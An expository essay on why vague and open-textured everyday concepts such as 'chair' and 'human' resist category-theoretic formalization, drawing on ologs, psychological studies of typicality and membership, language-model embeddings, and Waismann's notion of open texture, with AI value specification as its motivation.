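# Vague and open-textured everyday concepts as an obstacle to category-theoretic formalization

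## What a category records, and why everyday concepts are a difficult case

Category theory is a branch of mathematics that describes things through the arrows between them. Samuel Eilenberg and Saunders Mac Lane introduced it in the 1940s for work in algebraic topology, and it has since spread to logic, computer science and database design. It is attractive because one small set of definitions covers very different material, from maps between shapes to the tables in a company's records.

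Everyday concepts such as *chair* and *human* are hard to formalize in category theory. They have better and worse examples, competent speakers hesitate over some cases, and nobody has thought about others at all. An arrow in a category, by contrast, either exists or does not, and two routes through a diagram are either equal or unequal. This mismatch matters outside philosophy mainly because some AI safety researchers hope to use category theory to define precisely what an artificial agent should value, and people describe what they value in everyday concepts.

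### An attempt at "chair"

Spivak and Kent (2011), in *Ologs*, gave a recipe for writing down a piece of knowledge as a category with English labels. They call the result an olog, short for "ontology log". A box in an olog stands for a type of thing, and its label is a singular noun phrase such as "a chair". An arrow stands for what they call an aspect, a way of regarding or measuring the thing, and one reads it as a sentence: box, arrow, box. A small olog for chairs might have these four arrows:

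$$\begin{aligned}
\text{a chair} &\xrightarrow{\ \text{has as seat}\ } \text{a seat}\\
\text{a chair} &\xrightarrow{\ \text{has as backrest}\ } \text{a backrest}\\
\text{a seat} &\xrightarrow{\ \text{has as height}\ } \text{a length in centimetres}\\
\text{a chair} &\xrightarrow{\ \text{has as sitting height}\ } \text{a length in centimetres}
\end{aligned}$$

The author of the olog would also declare a fact, namely that the sitting height of a chair is the height of its seat.

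Spivak and Kent allow an arrow only where it is a mathematical function, meaning that each instance of the first box leads to exactly one instance of the second. Two chairs may share a height, but each chair must have exactly one. By this rule "a person has a child" is not a valid arrow, since some people have no children and others have several. *Gene ologs* (2019), which applies the method to a standard vocabulary for describing genes, explains that the rule is meant to guarantee that arrows compose, so that one can follow "has as seat" and then "has as height" and arrive at a single length.

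Here is what happens when three doubtful chairs join an ordinary one.

| Candidate | Its seat | Its backrest | Its sitting height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen chair | one | one | 45 cm |
| Tree stump | the sawn top | none | 40 cm |
| Beanbag | part of the sack | another part, different for each sitter | depends on who sits in it, and how |
| Doll's chair | one | one | 6 cm |

The stump fails because its backrest arrow has no value, and the beanbag fails because two of its arrows each have more than one possible value. The doll's chair is more worrying than either because every arrow has exactly one value and the declared fact holds, yet nobody could sit on it.

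An author can get round the first two failures. Ologs permit unions of boxes, so the backrest arrow could point to "a backrest or nothing". The beanbag could have a set of heights instead of a single height; Spivak and Kent consider this move for fathers and their children, and note that the relation between a child and a set of children must then be dealt with later. They also use a new box for the pairs themselves, here "a pair (c, l) where c is a chair and l is a height at which someone sits in c", with one arrow to the chair and another to the length. *Knowledge Representation in Bicategories of Relations* (2017) builds ologs from relations, which can link one thing to several others or to none. Relations compose too, so category theory does not require the one-answer rule. Spivak and Kent chose it because they find the category of relations harder to reason about. But a relation either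 holds between two things or does not, so a relational olog, like a functional one, cannot record that a beanbag sort of has a backrest.

To exclude the doll's chair, the author could relabel the box "a chair on which a human can sit". That might work, although a toddler may be able to sit on a doll's chair, but the author would then have to decide what counts as a human.

Most of the trouble comes from the boxes. Spivak and Kent ask that each type be a distinction that the author makes and can recognize, and for which the author can document instances, so that the class appears to the author as a well-defined set. So before anyone draws an arrow, somebody has already made a *sharp classification*, which assigns every case to exactly one of "falls under the concept" and "does not".

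Spivak and Kent would not count this as a defect. An olog records its author's view of the world, and they warn that disagreeing with an olog does not mean it contains an error. Their example is an olog that assigns a man and a woman to each marriage. They write that a reader who believes some marriages join two men or two women has a different world-view, and that neither party's olog has a problem. *Ologisms* (2017) repeats that the rules ensure structural soundness, not faithfulness to reality. *Gene ologs* accepts this consequence and acknowledges that one of its diagrams ignores genes with RNA genomes.

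This defence is good enough for a furniture dealer, who is present to decide whether a new delivery belongs in the table of chairs. If an item does not fit, the dealer can redraw the olog, as Spivak and Kent advise scientists to do when data do not fit. The defence is much weaker when the diagram has to be used without its author present.

### From the diagram to the definitions

A **category** consists of objects and of arrows, or **morphisms**, between them. If $f$ is an arrow from $A$ to $B$ and $g$ is an arrow from $B$ to $C$, the category also contains their composite, an arrow $g \circ f$ from $A$ to $C$, read "first $f$, then $g$". **Composition** is associative, meaning that $h \circ (g \circ f) = (h \circ g) \circ f$, and every object has an identity arrow, which leaves any arrow it is composed with unchanged. In the chair olog, the objects are the boxes. In the category **Set**,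 the objects are sets and the arrows are functions. The definition doesn't cover what an object is like inside, so a category records an object only through its arrows. The Yoneda lemma makes precise how much those arrows determine about the object.

A diagram **commutes** when any two routes through it with the same start and the same end are equal. Write $s$ for "has as seat", $h$ for "has as height" and $k$ for "has as sitting height". The fact declared above is then the equation

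$$k = h \circ s.$$

Spivak and Kent argue that the ability to declare such equations distinguishes a category from a graph of dots and arrows. In their example, a person's mother is the woman in the pair of that person's parents. They urge authors to declare even obvious facts because, they argue, what is most obvious in a situation is also most essential to it.

A **functor** is a map from one category to another that sends objects to objects and arrows to arrows, and preserves identities and composition, so that $F(g \circ f) = F(g) \circ F(f)$. Spivak and Kent use functors to fill ologs with data and to translate between ologs. A functor from an olog to **Set** assigns each box a set of instances and each arrow a function between those sets, and every declared fact becomes an equation that the data must satisfy. In practice this is a database with one table for each box and one column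 for each arrow. A functor between two ologs matches each box in one person's olog with a box in another's, and each arrow with an arrow or a chain of arrows. Even when neighbours can translate between their ologs, the whole group may not share a common language. Spivak and Kent compare this to a Möbius band, on which any two of three people can agree about compass directions but all three together cannot.

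The last definition compares two functors. Let $I$ and $J$ be functors from the same category to the same category. A **natural transformation** $\alpha$ from $I$ to $J$ supplies, for each object $X$, an arrow $\alpha_X$ from $I(X)$ to $J(X)$, in such a way that for every arrow $f$ from $X$ to $Y$

$$\alpha_Y \circ I(f) = J(f) \circ \alpha_X.$$

Suppose that $I$ lists the chairs in a warehouse and $J$ lists the models in the manufacturer's catalogue. The transformation sends each chair to its model, each seat and backrest to its design, and each length to itself. For the arrow "has as sitting height", the equation requires that measuring a chair and looking up its model yield the same number. If the catalogue gives 45 centimetres and years of use have lowered the seat to 44.8, the equation fails, just as it would if someone had sawn the legs in half, because a commuting square requires exact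 equality.

Spivak and Kent suggest, as one direction for further work, that the instances of a type could form a space with distances instead of a bare set. Their example is the type "a human invention", where the cellphone is closer to the telephone than to artificial flavoring.

### Why an agent would need the word "human"

*Value specification* means stating what an artificial agent should bring about or avoid, in a form the agent can use. "Do not injure humans" works fairly well between people, who already share a rough idea of what a human is and what counts as an injury, but both terms are undefined when a programmer has to give the same instruction to a machine.

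The problem belongs to agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and want. Much of the older theory in this field places the agent outside its world. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses AIXI as a contrast to the agents it studies. AIXI is an idealized reasoner that is larger than its environment and interacts with it only in fixed ways, whereas the paper seeks a theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about. Such an agent is smaller than its world and cannot keep track of every particle in it, so it has to work with summaries. *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* claims that the problems of embedded agents mostly reduce to problems of abstraction. Its first example is a gas, which one can describe without keeping information about the separate particles. "Human" is also a summary, covering an enormous number of physical arrangements. A designer who wants the agent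 to protect humans has to make the agent's summary match the designer's own.

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of abstraction for AI alignment, has a hypothesis that would make that match fairly easy to achieve. His Natural Abstraction Hypothesis says that most human concepts summarize the information about a chunk of the world that is relevant far away from it, and that a wide range of cognitive architectures arrive at approximately the same concepts. If he is right, a designer might be able to point to the concept *human* inside the agent's own model without having to define it. But the hypothesis is a conjecture about minds and the world, and it claims only approximate agreement. Two concepts can both cover every typical human and still differ on embryos, or on patients whose brains have stopped working, and these are the cases where an instruction to protect humans would be hard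 to apply.

### Whether arrows carry the meaning

Wentworth also wrote an introduction to category theory, which *Intuitive introduction to Abstract Nonsense* recommends to readers who want to do something useful with categories. In the discussion of it on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers in AI alignment, one commenter pointed to a suggestion that abstraction might be a natural transformation between maps of the world. The example was the Poisson equation, which appears in electrostatics, Newtonian gravity and fluid dynamics. The person who replied welcomed the suggestion but asked to see the example in detail, being unsure whether relationships between morphisms are enough to represent everything that a real-world abstraction means.

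One can work the example out far enough to see what the doubt is about. Take a small category with two objects, "a distribution of sources" and "a potential", and one arrow between them, "produces". (The suggestion as first stated began from different domains. A natural transformation compares functors that start from the same category, so this version gives them one.) A first functor to **Set** reads the sources as a mass density $\rho$ and the potential as the gravitational potential $\Phi$, with $\nabla^2 \Phi = 4\pi G \rho$. A second reads them as a charge density $q$ and an electric potential $\varphi$, with $\nabla^2 \varphi = -q/\varepsilon_0$. If the sources occupy a bounded region and potentials vanish at infinity, each distribution produces exactly one potential, as the arrow requires. Now choose a constant $c$ and translate gravity into electrostatics by

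$$q = c\,\rho, \qquad \varphi = -\frac{c}{4\pi G \varepsilon_0}\,\Phi.$$

Solving the equation and then translating gives the same result as translating and then solving, so the square commutes. The commenter was right that a natural transformation captures what the two theories share.

However, masses attract one another, while like charges repel. The minus sign in the translation accounts for that difference, but the two-object category does not record it. To represent it by adding objects and arrows, a modeller has to know in advance that it matters. Physicists know that it does, but nobody has a complete list of what a diagram for "human" or "flourishing" would have to include.

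*Abstractions as morphisms between (co)algebras* applies a similar square to change over time. Letting the world run and then summarizing it must give the same result as summarizing it first and then running the simplified model. This is a sensible test of a summary, and the one-answer rule applies here too. If the summarizing arrow is a function and the summary includes whether a human is in the room, every state of the world has to yield a yes or a no.

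### The 2021 meeting on abstractions

In May 2021, category theorists and AI safety researchers met online to see whether they could help one another. The meeting grew out of exchanges between the Topos Institute, which works on applied category theory, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the mathematical foundations of AI safety. Spivak, who worked on ologs, organized it with Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant, and it ran for six days spread over three weeks. The Topos Institute's *Finding the Right Abstractions* (2021) calls the meeting a "hammer and nail situation" because category theory has tools for building flexible abstractions, and many people in AI safety feel they lack good ones.

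In *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary*, Joseph Hirsh writes that agency, intelligence, flourishing and control are at the core of AI safety but "have not yet been abstracted well mathematically". His list of open questions for category theorists begins with "What is human? What is flourishing?"

Hirsh, himself a category theorist, describes conversations in which a safety researcher would pose a problem, such as how to control an AI. A category theorist would often analyze the concept instead, asking, for example, whether a thermostat controls the temperature of the room or the room controls the thermostat. Hirsh sympathized with the category theorists, but in most of the conversations he witnessed, he heard no explicit attempt to move from analyzing concepts to supplying tools. His account paraphrases what one person overheard, so it is weak evidence about the field as a whole,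 but it fits the pattern of the Poisson exchange, in which an attractive proposal lacked a worked case.

He also argued that mathematicians have escaped from paradoxes by dropping an assumption that was supposed to hold everywhere and replacing it with structure. After Russell's paradox, for example, they stopped assuming that every description defines a set and specified how sets may be built from other sets. He proposed treating truth, intelligence and control the same way, and holding a second meeting to test whether the resulting abstractions were any good.

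For *chair* and *human*, the assumption to drop would be that every case lies either inside the concept or outside it. What should replace it depends on how the assumption fails. Membership can be graded. A beanbag seems to be more of a chair than a tree stump is and less of one than a kitchen chair, but a set cannot record these degrees. Some cases are borderline. If a carpenter planes away a chair's backrest one shaving at a time, the chair ends up as a stool, although no single shaving turned it into one, and at some point along the way even a speaker who knows all the measurements cannot say which it is. Other cases are unforeseen. Past use of the word "chair" does not settle whether it applies to a leg brace that locks at the knee and lets its wearer sit down with nothing underneath. Philosophers call the possibility of such cases open texture.

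## How people judge membership and typicality

Since the 1970s, psychologists have measured how people apply everyday concepts, mostly by asking students about ordinary things such as furniture, fruit and birds. Their results show what a formal version of *chair* or *human* would have to reproduce. Someone building a formalism might have good reasons to depart from these results, as lawmakers do when they define a word, but should at least know where the formalism differs.

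### Better and worse examples

On the traditional view, a concept is defined by a short list of features that all its instances share and nothing else has, and all instances fall under the concept equally. Eleanor Rosch doubted that most everyday words work this way. For each category, such as furniture or fruit, she asked people to rate how well each of 50 to 60 items fitted their "idea or image" of what the category name meant. These ratings measure *typicality*, or how good an example of a concept a thing is. Chairs came at the top of the furniture list and telephones near the bottom.

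Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, looked for the source of these ratings. They took 20 items from each of six categories, ranging from good examples to poor ones, and gave 400 students 90 seconds per item to list its attributes. Each student saw one item from each category, so 20 students described each item. Two judges then deleted obviously false attributes and filled in obvious omissions. In four of the six categories, only one attribute applied to all 20 items, and in the other two none did. Even the shared attributes were mostly useless for a definition. For example, "you eat it" is true of every fruit but also of bread.

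They then gave each item $x$ a family resemblance score,

$$F(x) = \sum_{a \in A(x)} n_a,$$

where $A(x)$ is the set of attributes that $x$ has and $n_a$ is the number of items in the category, out of 20, that have attribute $a$. An item scores highly if it shares many attributes with many other members. These scores correlated strongly with the typicality ratings, and a later experiment found the same for narrower categories such as *chair* and *car*. Since nobody can vary the structure of a natural category, Rosch and Mervis also made up artificial ones out of letter strings. Strings that overlapped more with the rest of their category were easier to learn, and people rated them as more typical.

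Prototype theory, which grew out of this work, holds that people organize a concept around a *prototype*, and that a thing falls under the concept if it is similar enough to the prototype. *Concepts as Prototypes* (Hampton, 2006) treats the prototype as a summary of typical features, not as the single best example. The summary for apples can include the colours red, green and yellow, even though a single apple with all three would be strange.

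An olog can record each attribute as an arrow from the box "an object" to "yes" or "no", but it does not show how many yeses make something a piece of furniture, or which ones count for more.

The boundary also moves with context. In the early 1970s the linguist William Labov showed people line drawings of cup-like containers in different proportions and asked them to name each one. As the containers became wider relative to their depth, fewer people said "cup" and more said "bowl", but there was no width at which everyone switched. When he asked people to imagine mashed potatoes in the container instead of coffee, they started saying "bowl" at narrower widths. The drawings were the same, so a rule based only on shape cannot reproduce the answers.

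### Yes-or-no answers, given twice

A typicality rating does not show whether the thing is a member. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked about membership directly. Thirty Princeton undergraduates made yes-or-no membership judgments about 540 pairs, such as apple and fruit, and judged them again about a month later. Another 24 students rated the typicality of each pair. The first group agreed with one another, and with their own earlier answers, that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber is not. They disagreed about pairs of middling typicality, such as bookends and furniture, and often changed their answers.

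Over the whole list, 17% of answers went against the majority and 12% changed between the sessions. A replication in 2006 found 19% and 10%. These averages include many pairs that nobody found difficult. Hampton reports that people changed their minds about atypical items as much as 25% of the time.

Some of this was ignorance. Few students would know that a euglena is a single-celled organism, so they might well waver over whether it is an animal. But Hampton points out that some of the borderline cases were very familiar, such as whether a woman is an animal. Everyone in the study knew what a woman is, so the difficulty must have come from the word "animal".

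### The odd-number objection

In 1983, Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman raised the best-known objection to the use of typicality ratings. They found that people rate the typicality of odd numbers as readily as that of fruit. Yet *odd number* has an exact definition, and someone who finds 7 a better example than 447 does not doubt that 447 is odd. If people give graded ratings for a concept with a sharp boundary, graded ratings for *bird* or *chair* cannot show that those concepts have blurred boundaries.

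Hampton accepts this, and writes that people asked to rank examples will use whatever dimension lets them do it, which might be similarity for birds and familiarity for numbers. Similarly, for the everyday word *grandmother*, membership depends on being the mother of a parent, while typicality depends on white hair and home baking.

Hampton's defence of prototype theory starts from membership judgements. In *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* (1998), he reanalysed McCloskey and Glucksberg's published data, using 482 items in 17 categories. If people judge membership by similarity to a prototype, more people should count an item as a member the more typical it is. Different students gave the typicality ratings and the yes-or-no membership judgements, so nobody could have deliberately made the two sets agree.

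The raw correlation between mean typicality and the proportion of yes answers was 0.89. The lists for different categories contained different shares of true members, which affects how people use a rating scale, so Hampton subtracted a constant from each category's ratings. He then fitted the line

$$z = -2.91 + 0.57\,t,$$

where $t$ is the corrected typicality and $z$ turns into a predicted proportion of yes answers through the normal distribution. At $t = 4$ the formula predicts that about 26% of people will say yes, at $t = 5.1$ half of them, and at $t = 7$ about 86%. The curve accounted for some 86% of the variation between items. Part of that success is cheap, because everybody knows that a car is not an animal. For the 324 items on which between 5% and 95% of people said yes, the correlation between predicted and observed proportions was still 0.85.

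Hampton found 36 items far from the curve. People rated whales, porpoises and seals as fairly typical fish, but fewer accepted them as fish than the curve predicted. They rated tomatoes and olives as poor examples of fruit, but more accepted them as fruit than it predicted. He suggests that appearance matters more in typicality ratings and an item's underlying nature matters more in decisions about membership. The fit also varied a great deal between categories. Among fish, items with typicality ratings between 5 and 6 got anywhere from 20% to 90% yes answers.

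Lance Rips had used invented cases to argue that the separation goes deeper. In one of his stories, hazardous chemicals turn a birdlike creature into something like an insect. People judged it more similar to an insect but more likely to be a bird. Hampton objects that the same participants answered the questions about likelihood, typicality and similarity together, which may have encouraged them to vary their answers. He also objects that they agreed poorly about what the creature was. In a story from his own experiment, a special diet makes the offspring of two zebras look and behave like a horse. Only a third of participants said that it was really a zebra. So people give parentage some weight, but they don't reliably treat it as decisive. An author who wants to define *human* by ancestry therefore can't claim that ordinary usage already settles the question.

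*Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness* (Hampton, 2007) proposes the Threshold Model to explain typicality and graded membership together. In this model, each thing has some degree of similarity to a concept's prototype, and the concept has a threshold. A thing far above the threshold is a clear member, and a thing close to it is a borderline case. Robins and penguins can both be full members of *bird*, even though robins are more typical, because both lie well above the threshold. Hampton does not intend the model to cover concepts such as *odd number*, where people have a rule to apply.

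Similarity is not transitive, and people's judgments of membership sometimes aren't either. Hampton found in the 1980s that people will say a car headlight is a kind of lamp and that a lamp is a kind of furniture, but not that a headlight is furniture. In a mathematical category, the arrows from "headlight" to "lamp" and from "lamp" to "furniture" would have a composite, which would make a headlight furniture. The effect does not show up readily with biological kinds, and the linguist Anna Wierzbicka holds that "furniture" names a collection of things used together, not a type of thing. An olog author could also relabel the middle box "a household lamp", but would have to notice the problem first, and each arrow looks correct on its own.

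### Thresholds and criteria

Two people may disagree about whether something is a sport because they use different *criteria*, or because they share a criterion but set different *thresholds* for meeting it. Verheyen, White and Égré (2019), in *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*, give the example of three people who are asked about chess and hiking. One thinks a sport has to be competitive and gamelike, so chess qualifies. The other two think it has to take physical effort, but they require different amounts, and only one of them finds hiking strenuous enough.

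Researchers had mostly assumed that criteria vary between people, and that a person who changes an answer has only shifted their threshold. To test this, Verheyen and colleagues asked 60 psychology students in Leuven to judge the membership of 132 items across six categories, then repeated the task a month later. Three categories were ordinary (fish, sports and tools), and three served a particular goal, such as things to rescue from a burning house. Most of the items were borderline by design. The students changed 16% of their answers for the ordinary categories and 19% for the goal-based ones. Only eight items got the same answer from everyone both times, including goldfish, tennis, hammers and, for the burning house, people.

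A changed answer does not reveal its own cause, so the researchers looked at patterns across items. Their statistical model sorts people into groups $g$, each with its own criterion. The probability that person $p$ says yes to item $i$ is

$$r_{ip} = S\big(\alpha_g(\beta_{gi} - \theta_p)\big),$$

where $\beta_{gi}$ is how well the item meets the group's criterion, $\theta_p$ is the person's threshold, $\alpha_g$ sets how abruptly the answers change, and $S$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when $\beta_{gi} = \theta_p$. Someone who lowers a threshold says yes to more items in roughly the same order. Someone who changes criterion puts the items in a different order, so that chess and darts might come in while hiking drops out.

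The model placed 73% of the students in a different group at the second session for at least one category. Within a given category, though, it moved only about one in five of the students who changed any answer, so most of the inconsistency need not involve a new criterion. Verheyen and colleagues also warn that they probably overestimate how common such changes are, because they picked categories in which earlier work had found two groups of people. A model that allows two groups also cannot show whether there are two ways of thinking about sports or a continuous range. Hampton had argued for a continuous range, while admitting that few people had looked for clusters. Still, the study makes it hard to maintain that each person has one fixed criterion and varies only its strictness.

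Some differences between people are systematic. In *Age-related degree and criteria differences in semantic categorization*, Verheyen, Droeshout and Storms (2019) analysed the decisions of 1,868 adults about eight categories. Young and older adults used different criteria, and older adults also had lower thresholds for membership. Courts can also change criteria. Verheyen, White and Égré mention a French court that departed from the country's highest court of appeal in 2015 and accepted that a fetus can be a victim of involuntary homicide. This in effect changed the criterion for being a person.

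Adding a third answer for doubtful cases did not make people's judgements more consistent in a study by Hampton and his student Bayo Aina. One group answered yes or no, another chose between "definitely yes", "possibly" and "definitely no", and both answered again a week later. With two options, 83% of answers stayed the same, compared with 73% with three. More options give more chances to change, so Hampton merged "possibly" with each of its neighbours in turn. Either way, 84% of answers then stayed the same, about as many as with a plain yes or no. People were no more consistent about what was definitely furniture than about what was furniture. More than 5% of answers went from one "definitely" to the other.

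### What one number leaves out

A convenient way to summarize all these answers is a *graded membership*, a number from 0 to 1 for the degree to which something falls under a concept. If half of all answers to "Is chess a sport?" are yes, for example, chess might get the value 0.5, but at least three different populations would produce that number.

| How people decide | Yes answers for chess | What happens on a retest |
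|---|---|---|
| Half always say yes and half always say no | 50% | Nobody changes |
| Everyone tosses a coin for each item | 50% | Half the answers change, independently for each item |
| Everyone tosses a coin between competition and effort as the criterion | 50% | Half the answers change, and darts changes along with chess |

The number is accurate in every row, but it can't be used to predict the retest. Real data are probably a mixture. Hampton's 1998 analysis pools answers across people, so it has the same weakness, as he acknowledges. He thinks the pooling is tolerable because the items people disagreed about were largely the ones on which individuals wavered.

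A single scale with movable thresholds cannot replace the criteria either. If hiking lies above chess on the scale, anyone whose threshold admits chess must also admit hiking. The scale therefore cannot fit both a person who accepts only chess and a person who accepts only hiking, unless one of them made a mistake. Hampton and Wenchi Yeh found signs of such conflicting orderings in typicality ratings of birds. People who rated a goose as more typical than others did tended to do the same for a turkey, which resembles it, but this tendency was weaker for a pelican. We would expect this pattern if people weight the features of a bird differently. Averaging the ratings for each bird erases the pattern.

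People call items "intermediate" for different reasons. When Hampton asked people why they had done so for certain items, they said in 31% of cases that it depended on whether one took the category broadly or narrowly, in 15% that it depended on how one defined the category, and in 25% that they did not know enough about the item. An agent should handle lack of knowledge differently from an unclear category, because it can look up what a euglena is, but no further facts about bookends will settle whether they are furniture. Koriat and Sorka (2017) add that confidence is a separate quantity. People who made the same membership decisions several times were faster and more confident when they gave their own more frequent answer.

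### Language models and the same data

Large language models learn from enormous amounts of human language use, so they might have picked up this structure without anyone formalizing it. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 models against data on 1,049 items in 34 categories, taken from Rosch's experiments and from McCloskey and Glucksberg. They used embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model.

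To test membership, an algorithm sorted the embeddings into clusters, which were then compared with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged about 0.55 at their best internal layer. The typicality test measured whether items that people rate as more typical have embeddings closer to that of the category name, for example whether "robin" is closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. The rank correlation with human ratings was 0.38 for BERT, an older and much smaller kind of model, and below 0.15 for most models of the type that chatbots use. The layers that best separated the categories did worse on typicality than the input layer.

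These embeddings therefore capture much of how people sort items into broad categories, but little of how they order items by typicality within a category. This is a mixed result for a designer who hopes, with Wentworth, to find the concept *human* already present in an agent's own model. It is also a narrow result, because Shani and colleagues needed access to the models' internals and so could not test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude. Their typicality test uses distances between embeddings, not answers to questions, so a model could fail it and still rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin when prompted. None of their three main measures tests whether a model is uncertain about the same borderline cases as people are.

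Their third measure scores a set of clusters $C$ for items $X$ by

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta\,\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c \in C}\sum_{i \in c}\lVert e_i - \bar e_c\rVert^2,$$

which adds the information that a cluster gives about an item's identity to the average spread of the embeddings $e_i$ around their cluster's centre $\bar e_c$, weighted by $\beta$. The models' clusters got lower scores than the human categories, and Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress more aggressively while people keep more nuance. The comparison is less surprising than it looks. Their clustering algorithm, k-means, searches for groups with little spread, and spread is half of what the score penalizes. Human categories would probably lose on this measure even if the models represented them rather well.

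### Requirements for a formalism

The experiments suggest seven things to ask of any formal version of an everyday concept.

1. Clear cases should stay clear. Kitchen chairs are furniture and cucumbers are not, however the formalism treats bookends.
2. It should allow borderline cases without drawing a sharp line around them, since people are no steadier about "definitely" than about "yes".
3. Typicality and membership need separate places. A penguin is an odd sort of bird but fully a bird, and 447 is exactly as odd as 7.
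4. Membership should mostly rise with similarity to the clear cases, but other facts must be able to override similarity, as they do for whales.
5. A change of criterion should look different from a change of threshold, both between people and within one person.
6. Context should be able to move the boundary, as mashed potatoes did for Labov's cups.
7. A chain of "is a kind of" links should be able to weaken or break, or headlights will end up as furniture.

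## Open texture: cases that no definition foresaw

Every item in these experiments already existed and had a name, and even the people who wavered over bookends had seen some and heard others talk about them. Friedrich Waismann, a philosopher in the interwar Vienna Circle, was interested in things nobody has encountered yet. He argued that past use of a word leaves some of these cases undecided, and he called this property of concepts *Porosität* (porosity). The philosopher William Kneale suggested the English name, *open texture*.

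### Waismann's argument

The Vienna Circle tied meaning to testing. Its leader, Moritz Schlick, wrote in 1936 that the meaning of a proposition is the method of its verification (quoted in Thornton's *Closing In on Open Texture*, 2023). Some philosophers went further and held that one could translate a statement about a cat or a chair into statements about what someone would see, hear and feel, without loss of meaning. Waismann replied in *Verifiability* (1945, reprinted in 1968) that nobody could ever finish checking such a statement.

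Waismann imagines saying that there is a cat next door and going to look. He can touch the cat, pat it and get it to purr. If the creature later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying, our use of "cat" does not settle whether it is a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties. He also imagines a being that looks, talks and behaves like a man but is only one span tall, about 23 centimetres. This case resembles the doll's chair, but more is at stake in deciding whether the being is a man.

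Waismann thinks scientific words are open-textured too. Gold seemed to have an exact definition, for instance by its spectral lines. He asks what we would say about a substance that looked like gold and passed every chemical test for gold, but gave off a new kind of radiation. He grants that such things do not happen, but thinks the mere possibility shows that we may one day have to modify the definition. In a passage that Shapiro and Roberts (2019) discuss in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, he concludes that most empirical concepts "are not delimited in all possible directions". We distinguished gold from other metals and from alloys, which was all we needed, and did not probe any further.

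Ogleznev (2022) sets out the general argument in three steps in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*. A description of a physical thing is never complete, because one can always add another detail. The definition of an empirical word is therefore also incomplete, because it cannot provide for every detail that might turn up. Nobody can conclusively verify a statement whose words have incomplete definitions.

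Waismann needs more than the incompleteness of descriptions to show that definitions are incomplete. A definition can ignore almost everything about a thing and still decide every case. "Gold is the element with atomic number 79" mentions one property, and a new kind of radiation would not change whether something counts as gold. Waismann must also show that some of the ignored details would matter to us if they turned up. His argument therefore depends heavily on his examples, which are more convincing for cats and men than for gold.

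### The chair that vanishes

An example in Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) is even closer to the olog for chairs. Someone sees a chair and goes to fetch it, but it disappears. A few moments later it is back, and people can touch it. Then it disappears again, or seems to. Wittgenstein asks whether we have rules for deciding if "chair" covers such a thing, and whether we miss them when we use the word.

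While it is there, the vanishing chair satisfies every arrow and declared fact in the olog, just as the doll's chair did. It would also score well on Rosch and Mervis's measure of family resemblance, which is based on shared attributes. Vanishing would add at most one point, since no other chair does it. The chair would lose no points for vanishing, because people given 90 seconds to list a chair's attributes would not think to write "stays where it is".

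A scoring rule of this kind can rank a penguin below a robin because the birds differ in ways people have already noticed. Ogleznev nevertheless sees a historical link between open texture and prototype theory. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart took the term from Waismann in 1961 and described legal words as having a clear core and a doubtful penumbra, much as psychologists later spoke of central and peripheral members. Hart's example was a rule that bans vehicles from a park, which clearly covers cars but may or may not cover roller skates. The evidence for influence is mostly dates and similar vocabulary, and Ogleznev concedes that Hart's example concerns fringe cases people already know about, which makes roller skates more like bookends than like the vanishing chair.

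Waismann published first, but Ben-Yami (2025), in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, finds that Waismann had seen drafts of Wittgenstein's book and heard him present related ideas, and that one of Waismann's key examples derives closely from them. Waismann took the missing rules to show that verification could never be complete, while Wittgenstein thought the word "chair" was no worse for lacking them. Wittgenstein describes someone who always checks for an abyss behind the front door before stepping through. We can imagine that person's doubt without sharing it. He also says that a signpost is in order if it fulfils its purpose under normal circumstances.

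### Whether this is just vagueness

*Vagueness*, the presence of borderline cases along a known range of variation, also leaves cases undecided. Shapiro and Roberts define open texture in a way that one can write as a formula. Let $D$ mean "the established use of the word, together with the non-linguistic facts, determines that". A predicate $P$ has open texture if

$$\Diamond\,\exists a\,\big(\neg D\,P(a)\ \wedge\ \neg D\,\neg P(a)\big),$$

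that is, if there could be a thing $a$ for which nothing settles that $P$ applies and nothing settles that it does not.

Shapiro (2025), in *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories*, admits that this formula may not be quite right, because on some views of vagueness, including his own, an ordinary borderline case satisfies it too. When a carpenter is halfway through planing away a chair's backrest, nothing settles whether "chair" applies to the object. That case is actual, so it is also possible, and the formula is satisfied. Shapiro adds that cases of open texture typically arise unexpectedly. This is true, but it describes how we come across them without explaining how they differ from ordinary borderline cases.

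Waismann had proposed a test. More accurate rules can remedy vagueness, he wrote, and they cannot remedy open texture. Shapiro and Roberts illustrate the first half with "tall". If everyone agrees to call a man tall when his height is at least 1.835 metres, one rule deals with men of every height. A minimum height for backrests would do the same for the planed chair. The second half sounds wrong at first, because a rule about vanishing chairs is easy to write. The trouble is that it does nothing for the next surprise. With $a$ standing for a possible case and $R$ for a finite set of rules, the claim is that

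$$\forall a\,\exists R\ (R \text{ settles } a) \quad\text{is true, while}\quad \exists R\,\forall a\ (R \text{ settles } a) \quad\text{is false.}$$

For a vague word that varies along one known scale, a single cutoff makes the second statement true of every case on that scale.

Even a rule as strict as "A chair is whatever meets these five conditions, and nothing else is a chair" can leave doubtful cases, because, as Wittgenstein argues, the words in the conditions can raise the same doubts. If someone explains "Moses" as the man who led the Israelites out of Egypt, one can go on to ask about "Egypt" and "Israelites", and the questions would not stop at "red" or "sweet". A rule with perfectly clear conditions might still classify a case in a way that nobody would accept. Ogleznev discusses a definition of "vehicle" as a mechanical device for transport that makes noise and pollutes the air.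 This definition clearly excludes a silent electric car, but we would still call the car a vehicle.

Waismann treats these two failures as one when he says both that a definition leaves gaps and that we may have to modify it. Anyone who writes a formal definition should distinguish them, because a program can report that it has reached a gap, whereas a program applying a complete but mistaken definition will report nothing unusual.

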